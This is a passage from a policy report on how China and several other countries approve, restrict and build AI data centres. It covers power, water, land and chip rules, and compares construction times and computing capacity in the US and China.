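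*The Race to Power AI* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, claims that building and operating a data centre in western China costs 50–70% of what it does in the east. That figure can't include the computers in an AI data centre, which cost about the same in both regions.

### What the renewable power rule requires

New data centres in the hubs must get more than 80% of their annual electricity from renewable sources. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, notes that the official wording of this requirement has changed from "strive for" to "ensure". A company can comply by connecting directly to a wind or solar farm or by buying green certificates. A site that buys certificates may still run on coal power from the grid. Coal supplies about 70% of the electricity that China's data centres use, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted in *The Race to Power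 AI*.

Direct connections between renewable power plants and data centres are becoming more common. In May 2026 a 500 MW solar farm on the edge of the Tengger Desert began supplying a China Mobile data centre in Zhongwei, and a 1.5 GW wind farm was due to follow in September, mainly to provide power at night. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) reports that the two should meet the cluster's annual demand of 2.29 billion kWh. That is an annual total, so the data centres will still need the grid or storage on still nights.

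A July 2026 plan requires companies, for the first time, to plan new data centres alongside renewable projects (DIGITIMES, *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan*, 2026). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), planning the two together is also meant to use wind and solar power that western provinces would otherwise waste.

### How Beijing restricts construction

The government also uses energy limits to influence where data centres are built. Beijing sets energy targets for each province, and since late 2022 it has not counted additional renewable energy towards the limit on total use. A province with plenty of wind can therefore approve more data centres than one that depends on coal. BloombergNEF ranks the Yangtze River Delta as the country's most competitive location, but expects high power costs and energy quotas to restrict its growth.

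In 2026 regulators reportedly added a much blunter control. U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of a body that advises the US Congress, describes guidance to local governments and state-owned companies with different rules for three sizes of project:

| Size of project | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| Small (under 300 million yuan, 1,000 racks and 2,500 kW) | Local governments and state-owned companies may not build it |
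| Medium | Needs approval in advance |
| Large | Must be in a national hub |

Projects outside the hubs lose subsidies and access to the grid. Developers who misreport a data centre's size can't file new projects for three years, which discourages them from misstating it to get into the category with the easiest rules.

Regulators have not published this guidance, and Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) called it a rumour. BloombergNEF also says large projects now need national approval before construction, which makes the broad account more likely to be right. If so, the local filing is no longer enough for the 300 MW campus, and a company could not build it outside the hubs.

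Chip restrictions can stop a project that already has land and power. In late 2025 regulators told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would review more advanced projects individually (Kaohoon International, *China Orders State-Funded Data Centers to Drop Foreign AI Chips*, repeating a Reuters report). An earlier instruction had asked operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese manufacturers (PC Gamer, *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*). A draft five-year plan for a $295 billion national data-centre network would require 80% domestic technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*).

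These rules serve industrial policy and have nothing to do with a site's neighbours. They slow construction in the short term because Chinese manufacturers must first make enough chips to replace the foreign ones.

### Why local officials compete for projects

A data centre quickly adds to a local government's investment and growth figures, which affect officials' careers. Provinces set public targets for computing capacity. Hu and Ma (2026) report in the state newspaper China Daily that the governor of Gansu promised that the Qingyang cluster would grow from 100,000 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) at the end of 2025 to more than 150,000 in 2026. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan for a computing and energy hub, sets a target of 100,000 petaflops by 2027 and relies partly on computing centres in distant Xinjiang to meet it.

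Places outside the hubs also compete for data centres. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, subsidises computing and electricity, and had invested 1.085 billion yuan from a 2 billion yuan industrial fund by June 2026, according to Zhang and Xu (2026) in an official newspaper. Dongguan, in the south, plans a 100 billion yuan computing park of 9,000 acres in the small coastal town of Shatian. Frank Chen (2026) reports in *Backlash vs boom* that towns and counties are winning investment from some major cities, and that some experts fear the competition will lead to overbuilding.

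Guizhou began building data centres earlier than most provinces, but they have done little for local incomes, according to DSET, a Taiwanese research institute quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. By DSET's figures, Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country and its debt burden is among the heaviest of any province. These figures cover the whole province, which also borrowed heavily for roads and bridges, so they can't isolate the effect of data centres on debt or wages.

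### Ulanqab and Zhangjiakou

Ulanqab, a city in north China, has fewer than two million people and was previously best known for potatoes and grassland. By the end of 2025 it had attracted 84 data-centre projects worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). By late August 2026 it had signed agreements for 109 projects with more than 7 million racks.

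Most of the racks in the agreements do not exist yet. Zhang (2026) reports in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*, a Global Times article, that Ulanqab had 720,000 racks, 460,000 of them in operation. That is about a tenth of the number agreed, so announcements overstate real plans in China as well as in the United States.

State media disagree about the number and value of the projects companies have signed in Inner Mongolia. Xinhua counted 12 projects worth 186 billion yuan at an August 2026 conference in Hohhot, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, counted 13 worth 136 billion yuan. The region's computing capacity already running nearly quadrupled in less than two years to 363,000 petaflops, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), and Ulanqab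 provides about half of it.

Claims about savings also need care. Chen Yangyuan's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* reports an Alibaba executive's claim that a data centre in Ulanqab could save 5 billion yuan a year on electricity compared with one of the same size elsewhere. If power were 0.3 yuan per kWh cheaper there, saving that much would require a data centre that draws about 1.9 GW around the clock. A promotional release from nearby Hohhot, where power costs about 0.36 yuan (5 US cents) per kWh, puts the saving for a large cluster at 50 million yuan, a hundredth as much.

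Zhangjiakou, in Hebei, belongs to an eastern hub and is closer to Beijing, about 40 minutes away by high-speed train (Andrew Stokols, *China's Data Center Boom: a view from Zhangjiakou*, 17 November 2025). The city once relied on coal and steel and hopes to replace them with renewable energy and data. A renewable energy company is building a 20 billion yuan computing centre there (Caixin, *Chinese Industrial Hub Stakes Future on Green, High-Tech*, 2025).

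Zhangjiakou also has an established AI site, Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei county. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that the site can supply 169 MW to its computing equipment and uses Nvidia chips. Both cities have prospered because they have wind power and are close to Beijing, a combination that Gansu and Ningxia lack.

### Idle data centres

Some local governments have built data centres that few customers want. Irene and Nick describe a report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily about one western city that put its AI data centre more than 20 km outside town for the cool weather and cheap land. Less than half of the racks held servers, and those servers ran at under 30% of their capacity, so the city used less than 15% of the capacity it had planned. Running the site cost more than 30 million yuan a year.

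By late 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation and almost 400 more planned or under construction. The US commission's staff also report utilisation below 30% at some centres. They blame outdated Nvidia chips, unreliable Chinese ones, and sites that are too small and scattered for the companies that need computing power.

Empty racks are better evidence of overbuilding than low server use, because operators need spare capacity for busy periods. Smith and colleagues assume for this reason that US servers running finished AI models will work at only 20% of their full load in 2030. Official figures show that daily use of AI models in China grew from 100 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. Some centres that were idle in 2024 may therefore have found customers since, though those with unsuitable chips probably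 have not.

Dagong Credit describes data-centre shortages alongside long-term idleness. Beijing can therefore consistently restrict small projects that local officials build to raise growth figures, while supporting the huge, modern sites that AI companies ask for.

### Land and compensation

Farmers in China hold rights to use land that belongs to the village, and the government can take it from them, whereas in the United States the farmer who sells land to a data centre usually wants to sell and the opponents are the neighbours. Groenewegen-Lau reports in *Oceans of data lift all boats* that Zhongwei relocated farmers who grew wolfberries and watermelons to make room for an industrial park with data centres. In Wuhu, farmland is becoming a "data island" for Huawei and three state telecoms companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*. Lee (2026),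 in *From potato farms to data centres*, describes construction replacing farms and grazing land around Ulanqab.

The Land Administration Law requires a county to assess the risk of unrest and post its compensation plan for at least 30 days before taking land. If most members of the village collective believe the plan breaks the law, the county must hold a hearing. Farmers receive payment for the land, resettlement, houses and crops, plus social security contributions. But provinces set standard land rates in advance, so farmers do not share in the higher price that a data centre developer might pay.

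Compensation terms can become public when a project has an international lender. *Inner Mongolia Clean energy transition project* (2025), a resettlement plan for a natural-gas project supported by the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), includes compensation standards and lists of affected households and ethnic-minority villages. Similar details for the data centres in Ulanqab would show whether farmers there received enough to replace their income.

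### Water in dry regions

Ulanqab's climate reduces the water data centres need for cooling, but water supply remains a problem. Data centres in Hohhot, which has similar weather, can use outside air directly for cooling on more than 200 days a year. On the remaining days, any site that relies on evaporation has the high peak water demand described earlier, in a region with little water to spare.

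CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) reports questions about whether Ulanqab, in a drought-prone region, has enough water to sustain its data centre boom. Answering them would require knowing each site's cooling method and peak daily water use, information that US companies often withhold about their own data centres.

### Consent, or no means to object?

Residents interviewed by foreign reporters mostly welcome the data centres. In Guizhou, Li Xixiu told AFP that villagers now find jobs nearby instead of having to leave. Bloomberg quoted a woman selling lunches to construction workers in Ulanqab, who asked, "How can this not be good?" But reporters who visit a construction site are more likely to meet people who earn money from it than people who have lost land or moved away.

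Neither AFP nor Bloomberg describes an organised protest. This is weak evidence of what people think, because China tightly controls dissent, especially over central government policies such as East Data, West Computing. CBS News interviewed farmers in Inner Mongolia for *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*, which describes "smooth sailing" for Chinese AI companies compared with American ones. This does not show that the farmers support the data centres, because they may see no benefit in complaining to a foreign broadcaster or to the officials who took their land.

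Objections sometimes succeed in China. In 2007, protests led the city of Xiamen to move a planned chemical plant. Herders in Inner Mongolia protested over coal mining on grassland in 2011. Residents can also petition officials or sue over compensation, though the government that hears a petition may be the one that sold the land and promised the computing capacity.

Residents of China also have fewer reasons to object. The government sets household electricity prices and keeps them low by charging industry more, so a new data centre does not directly raise its neighbours' bills. Higher bills are among the main complaints in the United States. A new road or a job near home matters more in a poor county than in a Virginia suburb. Some of the apparent support is therefore probably genuine.

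Since 2020, a village collective has been able to sell or lease the right to use some commercial land directly to a company if two-thirds of its members or their representatives agree. Such a vote would be reasonable evidence that a village wanted a data centre, provided that officials did not pressure the voters. When the government takes the land, villagers can dispute the payment but cannot vote on the project, so a lack of objections doesn't show that they approve of it.

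## How do other countries permit or restrict data centres?

Ireland controls new data centres mainly through grid connections, the Netherlands limits their size, and Singapore rations capacity. The United Kingdom lets developers of large projects ask a minister to decide instead of the local council, and in Abu Dhabi the state leads construction. Several of these arrangements moved disputes elsewhere instead of settling them. In Chile and Uruguay, objections over water changed how projects would be cooled.

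### Ireland's grid rules

Data centres used about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. Most are around Dublin, where the grid has little spare capacity. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to connect a data centre only if it suited the electricity system's needs. The operators had to consider whether the area was short of capacity, and whether the site could generate its own power or cut its demand. EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, then signalled that it would accept no new data centres around Dublin until about 2028.

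The CRU rejected a formal moratorium. But its criteria were so demanding that they amounted to one in practice, according to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry.

Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains that a new Irish connection policy replaced the 2021 direction in December 2025 and applies to all new applications. Under the main criteria listed in DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), a data centre that needs more than 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW) must bring new generation that can run on demand, on site or nearby, and new renewable plants must produce at least 80% of the electricity it uses in a year. Grid operators still consider whether the area is short of capacity, so they can turn down a site near Dublin.

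A data centre with a 100 MW connection that draws 50 MW on average would use 438 million kWh a year, so new renewable plants would have to produce about 350 million kWh. Onshore wind turbines that average 28% of their maximum output would need a capacity of roughly 140 MW. On still days the site would depend on its other generation, or on the grid. If the owner builds a gas plant for those days, the country gains a backup supply, but neighbours may object to the pollution.

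In *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, O'Neill and Loughrey describe the change as a move from a moratorium to conditional access. The policy is new, and it is too early to know how many developers will accept the conditions.

### What happened when a developer left Dublin

The US developer Avaio Digital chose a site near Killala, in the western county of Mayo, because electricity was short around Dublin. Local people, including the novelist Sally Rooney, objected there too. The council approved the project, but in September 2026 the national planning body, An Coimisiún Pleanála, overturned the permission on climate grounds, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026).

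After Avaio's planned €1.5 billion data centre in Mayo was refused permission, government minister Alan Dillon said Mayo must remain a place where businesses can invest and create jobs (Connaught Telegraph, *Need to understand issues behind Mayo data centre refusal*, 2026). By December Avaio had dropped the project and was leaving Ireland. Its Irish subsidiary had lost only $1.2 million (The Irish Times, *US data centre developer exiting Ireland after dropping €1.5bn Mayo project*, 2026). A refusal before construction can therefore stop a large investment at little cost to the developer.

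In Ireland, people who commented on an application can appeal to the national planning body against a council's approval, which is unusual in Europe, and they can also go to court. The national body approved a data centre near Ennis, County Clare, in 2024, but the legal challenge ended only in October 2026, when the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis*, 2026). Councils also refuse projects. Later that month, Waterford's council turned down data centres in Kilmeaden because the village would lose its character.

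### The Dutch limit on very large sites

The Dutch restrictions followed a dispute over a data centre that Meta planned on farmland at Zeewolde. The local council supported the project, but the national government refused to sell the land it owned there. In February 2022 the government halted permits for very large sites for nine months. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch government won't sell Zeewolde land to Meta*, the government then decided to stop municipalities from allowing such sites in their zoning plans. The permanent ban took effect on 1 January 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch data center market*.

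The Dutch ban applies only to data centres with both more than 10 hectares of built floor space and a grid connection of 70 MW or more, so a 200 MW data centre with 9 hectares of floor space would not be banned. The legal text on Overheid.nl, a government website, exempts only a few locations in Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon, two northern municipalities.

A developer can also divide a project into parts that are approved separately. In Amsterdam, Pure DC is building three 85-metre towers for Microsoft that will use as much electricity as all the households in Haarlem. The province of North Holland approved each tower as a separate data centre, according to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*. Yet the 2022 rule counted buildings that function together as one data centre, according to CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national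 guidelines are passed*. The strictness of a size limit therefore depends on what officials count as one site.

At least seven very large data centres were going ahead in the Netherlands in March 2026. Parliament had just passed a motion to curb their growth, but developers already had most of the permits, according to IO+'s *Construction of mega data centers continues despite opposition* (2026). Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands* lists four of the seven in Haarlemmermeer, near Amsterdam. The area already has more than 30 data centres, and residents are opposing the new ones.

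The government still allows very large data centres in some places, but local people there don't necessarily want them. By July 2022, the council of Hollands Kroon was trying to prevent more data centres (Kavanagh, 2022, *Another Netherlands municipality wants to prevent hyperscale data centres*). Some farmers tried to overturn a permit for further Microsoft data centres because of their water use. The industry association replied that this water use was 0.042% of the Dutch total and that households have priority in a shortage (Data Center Dynamics, *Dutch province of Flevoland enforces temporary data center moratorium*). That priority protects drinking water but is less reassuring to farmers, who also need water in a drought.

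### Singapore's competition for capacity

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it has little land or renewable energy. It reopened applications in 2022, but companies had to compete for a fixed amount of capacity. It awarded 80 MW in the first round in 2023 and opened a second round in December 2025 with at least 200 MW on offer.

In Singapore, two government agencies, the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, choose which data centre proposals receive capacity. According to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*, applicants had until 31 March 2026 to submit plans for data centres with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or better at full load. The agencies received more than 20 proposals. On 21 August they provisionally allocated 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, according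 to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2026).

The four companies promised to get at least half of their power from sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen, low-carbon ammonia and solar panels on buildings. The agencies also judged how much each project would contribute to research and the wider economy. They chose the winners less than five months after the deadline but will wait another 18 to 24 months before considering a third round, so a company that lost in August may be unable to apply again until 2028.

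All four data centres will be on Jurong Island, an industrial area occupied mainly by oil and chemical plants. This keeps noise and generators away from homes. But the two rounds together awarded only 280 MW, less than the 300 MW campus in the earlier example.

Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which had almost no data centres in 2021 and soon became one of the largest markets in South-East Asia. Johor then had its own water problem, and in November 2025 state officials said they would no longer approve the types of data centre they considered the heaviest water users.

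### Ministers, councils and courts in the United Kingdom

The UK has about 2 GW of data-centre capacity, and the government wants 6 GW of AI capacity by 2030. Councils in England still decide most applications, but under national policy they should give substantial weight to the country's need for data centres, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026).

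Since January 2026, developers in England have also been able to avoid the council by getting a "section 35 direction" from a minister. This moves the project into the planning system for nationally significant infrastructure, such as major roads and power stations. Planning inspectors examine the project, and a minister makes the final decision. Under the standard legal limits, this takes about 16 months from the application, not counting the consultation developers must do first. A council has 13 weeks to decide a large application, or 16 weeks if the project needs an environmental impact assessment, though developers often agree to more time.

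The national route is therefore not obviously faster, but it has the advantage that the decision does not depend on local councillors. When the House of Lords debated the change, Lord Jamieson asked which data centres would count as nationally significant. The government replied that a later policy statement would set any size thresholds, according to Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations Debate* (2025).

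The government published a draft of that statement on 28 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026) reports that data centres with a computing load of at least 100 MW would enter the national system. However, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) applies the policy only to projects whose developers request a direction, so a developer with a supportive council can still apply locally. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and a committee of MPs is examining the draft.

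Without waiting for the final policy, ministers issued a direction for a campus in Dartford in July and another for the Longmarsh campus in Norfolk on 4 December (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026)). MPs had discussed the Longmarsh scheme two days earlier in a debate about the loss of farmland.

### Growth zones and a voluntary covenant

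Planning permission for a data centre does not guarantee it a power supply. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a typical project takes 34 months from final approval to first operation in the UK, compared with 24 months in the United States. Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in the UK. The 34-month figure is shorter than these waits, but it includes projects that generate their own power while they wait for a connection.

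The UK government has designated five AI Growth Zones, each able to support more than 500 MW, where data centres will get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. It also offers help to projects outside the zones that it considers strategic, if they meet the tests in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026).

Strategic projects must cover the energy costs they create and negotiate a local investment plan with residents. Their designs should achieve a PUE of 1.3 or better, limit the use of public water supplies and reuse waste heat where there is a nearby user. The covenant is voluntary for other data centres. Unlike the US Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the covenant lets the government withhold a benefit, since strategic projects that fail the tests don't get faster access to the grid.

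The covenant could also create new disputes. Clark and colleagues report that "exceptionally strategic" data centres will be able to run gas turbines on site while they wait for a grid connection. In Southaven, Mississippi, a similar temporary arrangement caused a large increase in air pollution and led to a federal lawsuit.

### Court challenges to UK approvals

Unlike residents in Ireland, residents in England cannot appeal against an approval. They can only ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, and they normally have six weeks to do so. That period ended in July 2026 for a 107 MW data centre in Slough, so its owner could go ahead, according to Tritax Big Box REIT's *Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre*.

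Campaigners have focused on environmental assessments. In January 2026 ministers conceded that they had wrongly approved a data centre at Iver, Buckinghamshire, without one. Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026) reports that the campaign group Foxglove, which helped bring that case, is preparing to challenge a large project at Houghton Regis. Central Bedfordshire Council approved it without a formal assessment, and Foxglove argues that the council did not properly consider the project's greenhouse gas emissions.

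Skipping an assessment can save a developer months at the start but cause a longer delay later if a court cancels the permission. Opponents who win in court may not stop the project, because a new assessment may lead to the same decision.

### What the European Union can and cannot change

The EU does not approve individual data centres. Its rules require sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy performance, and it has started a common rating scheme. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes that these measures do not standardise permits or grid access, which still vary by country and often by city.

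In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended partly to simplify permits for data centres that use energy and water efficiently. In December 2025 it proposed faster permits for power grids, which could matter more than simpler data-centre permits to developers who already have land and planning permission. National authorities would still decide where data centres can go.

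Public funding has also moved slowly. In June 2025, the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned "AI gigafactories", which are large, publicly supported computing sites. A year later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that construction had not begun on any gigafactory.

Countries differ widely. France has identified sites that are ready for AI data centres. In Germany, a typical project takes 42 months from final approval to operation, longer than in any of the other nine countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared. Some developers are reportedly moving to Belgium to avoid the wait for a German grid connection.

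### Abu Dhabi's state-led campus

Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW data centre for OpenAI and its partners in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates. It is part of a 5 GW campus that the US and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building it. Its chairman is the country's national security adviser, a brother of the president. The first 200 MW was due to open in 2026.

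In Abu Dhabi, no elected council can refuse a project like G42's data centre campus, and state-controlled companies supply its power and water. The most important decision is the US government's, because the campus needs US licences to import advanced chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 chips of the previous generation on just over 200 MW. At that rate, the chips allowed under G42's first licence would use only about 70 MW.

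Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical UAE project takes 22 months from final approval to operation, the shortest in their study. Their figures exclude early planning and permits, so they do not show how quickly the state approves a site. They also leave out the war with Iran, whose military has threatened Stargate UAE. The researchers calculate that a 100 MW data centre in the UAE would normally be worth 3.5% more over its lifetime than one in the United States. A short war that delayed construction by six months and raised costs would make it worth 1.7% less.

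The lack of organised opposition in the UAE is weak evidence of what residents think, because the country restricts protest and most of its population are foreign workers who could lose their right to live there.

### Water disputes in Chile and Uruguay

In 2020 Chile's environmental authority approved a Google data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, that could take up to 169 litres of groundwater a second. Pumping continuously at that rate would take about 3.9 million US gallons a day, as much as the heaviest user in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample of 65 large facilities. Central Chile was in a long drought, and residents campaigned against the project.

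In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the permit and ordered a new assessment that accounted for climate change's effect on the aquifer. Google later withdrew the plan and said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

Google made a similar change to its plan for Canelones, near Montevideo in Uruguay. The first design would have used 7.6 million litres (2 million gallons) of drinking water a day. The public learned this in 2023 after a researcher went to court to make the environment ministry release the figure. That year, a drought left Montevideo's tap water salty. Google switched the design to air cooling, and construction began in 2024.

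Residents in both countries had a specific complaint that engineers could address, and courts could force the authorities to respond. The change probably increased electricity use on hot days, and it doesn't address other objections to data centres.

### Querétaro in Mexico

Querétaro, a dry state north-west of Mexico City, has become Mexico's main location for data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have cloud computing sites there. The state government promotes the industry, municipalities control land use, and the federal water commission grants rights to groundwater. Several of the state's aquifers lose more water each year than rain replaces, and in 2024 nearly the whole state was in drought.

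State officials and companies say modern cooling systems use little water. Campaigners reply that they cannot check this because the state does not publish figures for each site. The companies may be right about annual use, but campaigners would also need peak figures for the hot, dry spring, when households are short of water.

Electricity may limit the industry more than water does. Developers complain that there are too few transmission lines, and the federal government, not the state that invites developers, controls the national grid. Residents can challenge permits in court, but they lack figures for each site, so they have less to challenge than people in Uruguay did after the ministry released the figure for Canelones.

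### Which arrangements reduced conflict

No government tracks conflict over data centres, so any ranking of countries depends on individual cases. Chile and Uruguay have the best evidence that conflict fell, because new designs there removed most of the water use that people had objected to. Singapore avoided disputes at home by putting data centres on an industrial island, but this was possible only because it approved so few, and part of the conflict moved to Johor in Malaysia.

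Ireland's restrictions around Dublin moved a dispute to Mayo, and the Dutch ban left disputes in Haarlemmermeer and in one of the two municipalities it exempted. Ireland's new policy may do better, because it addresses the power shortage instead of only keeping data centres out of Dublin. England's national route changes who decides but not how a data centre affects its neighbours, so opponents are likely to turn to ministers and the courts. The covenant's local benefit plans have a better chance of reducing opposition, but no project has yet tested them.

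The times in the table are mostly legal limits or single examples, because few countries publish typical approval times. The rows for the United States and China summarise the previous two sections.

| Place | Who decides | Can residents appeal? | Can the grid refuse? | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Council, then national planning body on appeal | Yes, then court review | Yes, if the site fails the regulator's tests | 8-week legal limit for councils; years with an appeal and a lawsuit |
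| Netherlands | Municipality or province, within the national ban | Yes, those directly affected | It can put a site on a waiting list | Legal limit of 8 weeks, or 6 months for complex cases |
| Singapore | Two national agencies | No general right | The state allocates capacity first | Under 5 months from the deadline in 2026, but rounds are years apart |
| England, local route | Council | No, only court review | Rarely, but the wait can exceed 5 years | Legal limit of 13–16 weeks, often extended |
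| England, national route | Government minister | No, only court review | As above, with priority for strategic sites | About 16 months after the application |
| Abu Dhabi | State bodies and state-linked companies | No effective route | The state controls supply | Not published |
| Chile | Environmental authority and municipality | Yes, in environmental courts | A site must pass a connection study | Legal limit of 60 or 120 working days for the environmental review, extendable |
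| Querétaro | Municipality, state and federal water commission | Through the courts | Yes, where capacity is short | Not published |
| United States | City or county, with state permits | Usually through the courts; by referendum in some places | It can delay a site for years | About 17 months in the earlier example; 3 years for the Digital Gateway's rezoning |
| China | Local and provincial officials, within national limits | Mainly over compensation | Reportedly, outside the national hubs | Up to 18 months for land, according to one developer |

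## Do permitting rules explain how fast the United States and China add computing capacity?

Construction records show that the largest US AI data centres have opened about as quickly as Chinese ones, or more quickly. The United States also has several times as much AI computing capacity. The records don't support the common claim that faster approval lets China build data centres faster. Permits and grid connections slow some US projects, but China mainly lacks advanced chips, which faster approval cannot supply.

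Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the best-known version of the claim in November 2025. He estimated that a US project takes about three years from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer, and said that in China "they can build a hospital in a weekend" (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*). He gave no figure for a data centre in China.

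### Build times at five large sites

Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Colossus 2* reports that xAI had the first chips running in Memphis less than eight months after clearing land, helped by an existing building. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that the first building at a Texas campus on open land took 16 months. The Chinese construction times come from its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger*, both about sites in Inner Mongolia, and from its page on Alibaba's site in Zhangbei.

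| Site | Work began | First computers running | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, US | February 2025 | 8 months (239 MW) | 946 MW after 16 months |
| Stargate Abilene, US | May 2024 | 16 months (103 MW) | 206 MW after 19 months, 824 MW after 29 |
| VNET Ulanqab, China | March 2024 | 15 months (38 MW) | 221 MW after 20 months |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | May 2024 | 16 months (85 MW) | 169 MW after 20 months |
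| Huawei Horinger, China | October 2023 | 20 months (42 MW) | 170 MW after 34 months |

Abilene and Ulanqab took almost the same time to reach about 200 MW. Huang's figure of three years is too long for the first phase of either US site but reasonable for a very large campus. The US sites that Epoch AI tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW, though some of the dates are projections.

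These dates are approximate. Epoch AI assumed that fitting out a finished building at Ulanqab takes three months, but its default for US sites is 150 days, so the Chinese times may be slightly too short. The times also depend on what counts as "open". Phillips-Robins and colleagues say OpenAI powered up the first phase at Abilene in 13 months, three months before Epoch AI considers the first building fully operational.

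Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, give China a clearer advantage. They write that Chinese developers routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under 12 months because they face few power constraints, labour shortages or protests. The claim is based on a database of more than 1,000 Chinese facilities that their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells. Ordinary data centres may well be built faster in China than in the United States, even if the largest AI campuses aren't.

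US construction is also getting faster. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, found that build times had fallen by five months across 138 projects. These build times, like all the times in the table, cover only projects that broke ground. They leave out sites that counties refused and any time spent waiting for rezoning before construction.

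The claim about permits therefore depends on how long projects take before construction, and there is little evidence on this. The US example described earlier took about 17 months to get local approval, and one developer in China reported that getting land rights took up to 18 months. Chinese companies in favoured locations probably wait less, but nobody has published typical approval times for both countries.

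### A finished building may have few chips

Reports of new capacity can refer to buildings, electrical power or usable compute, and a site can have plenty of one but little of another. TechNode (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Chinese AI company Z.ai finished building a 1 GW-class data centre that uses only Chinese chips, but that only part of it was operating. Counting the full gigawatt because the building is complete would overstate the site's operating capacity.

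Power is a better measure, but a megawatt supports much more computing with some chips than with others. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak output of one H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022.

| Site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 (June 2026) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
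| VNET Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

The US sites get two to six times as much computing from each megawatt as the Chinese sites. Zhangbei gets the least because it uses the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with US export controls. Peak output understates how useful the H20 is for running trained models, because that work depends more on memory.

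Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the power of Huawei's Horinger data centre from its visible cooling equipment and its chips from Huawei's sales. Their 90% range is wide, at 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top is about an eighth of the figure for Colossus 2. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI sites in China, and they expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

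### How much each country has

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW |
| Electricity generated, 2025 | about 4.4 trillion kWh | 10.6 trillion kWh |
| Generating capacity added, 2025 | roughly 50 GW | over 450 GW |
| Share of the world's advanced AI computing, May 2025 | almost 75% | 14% |

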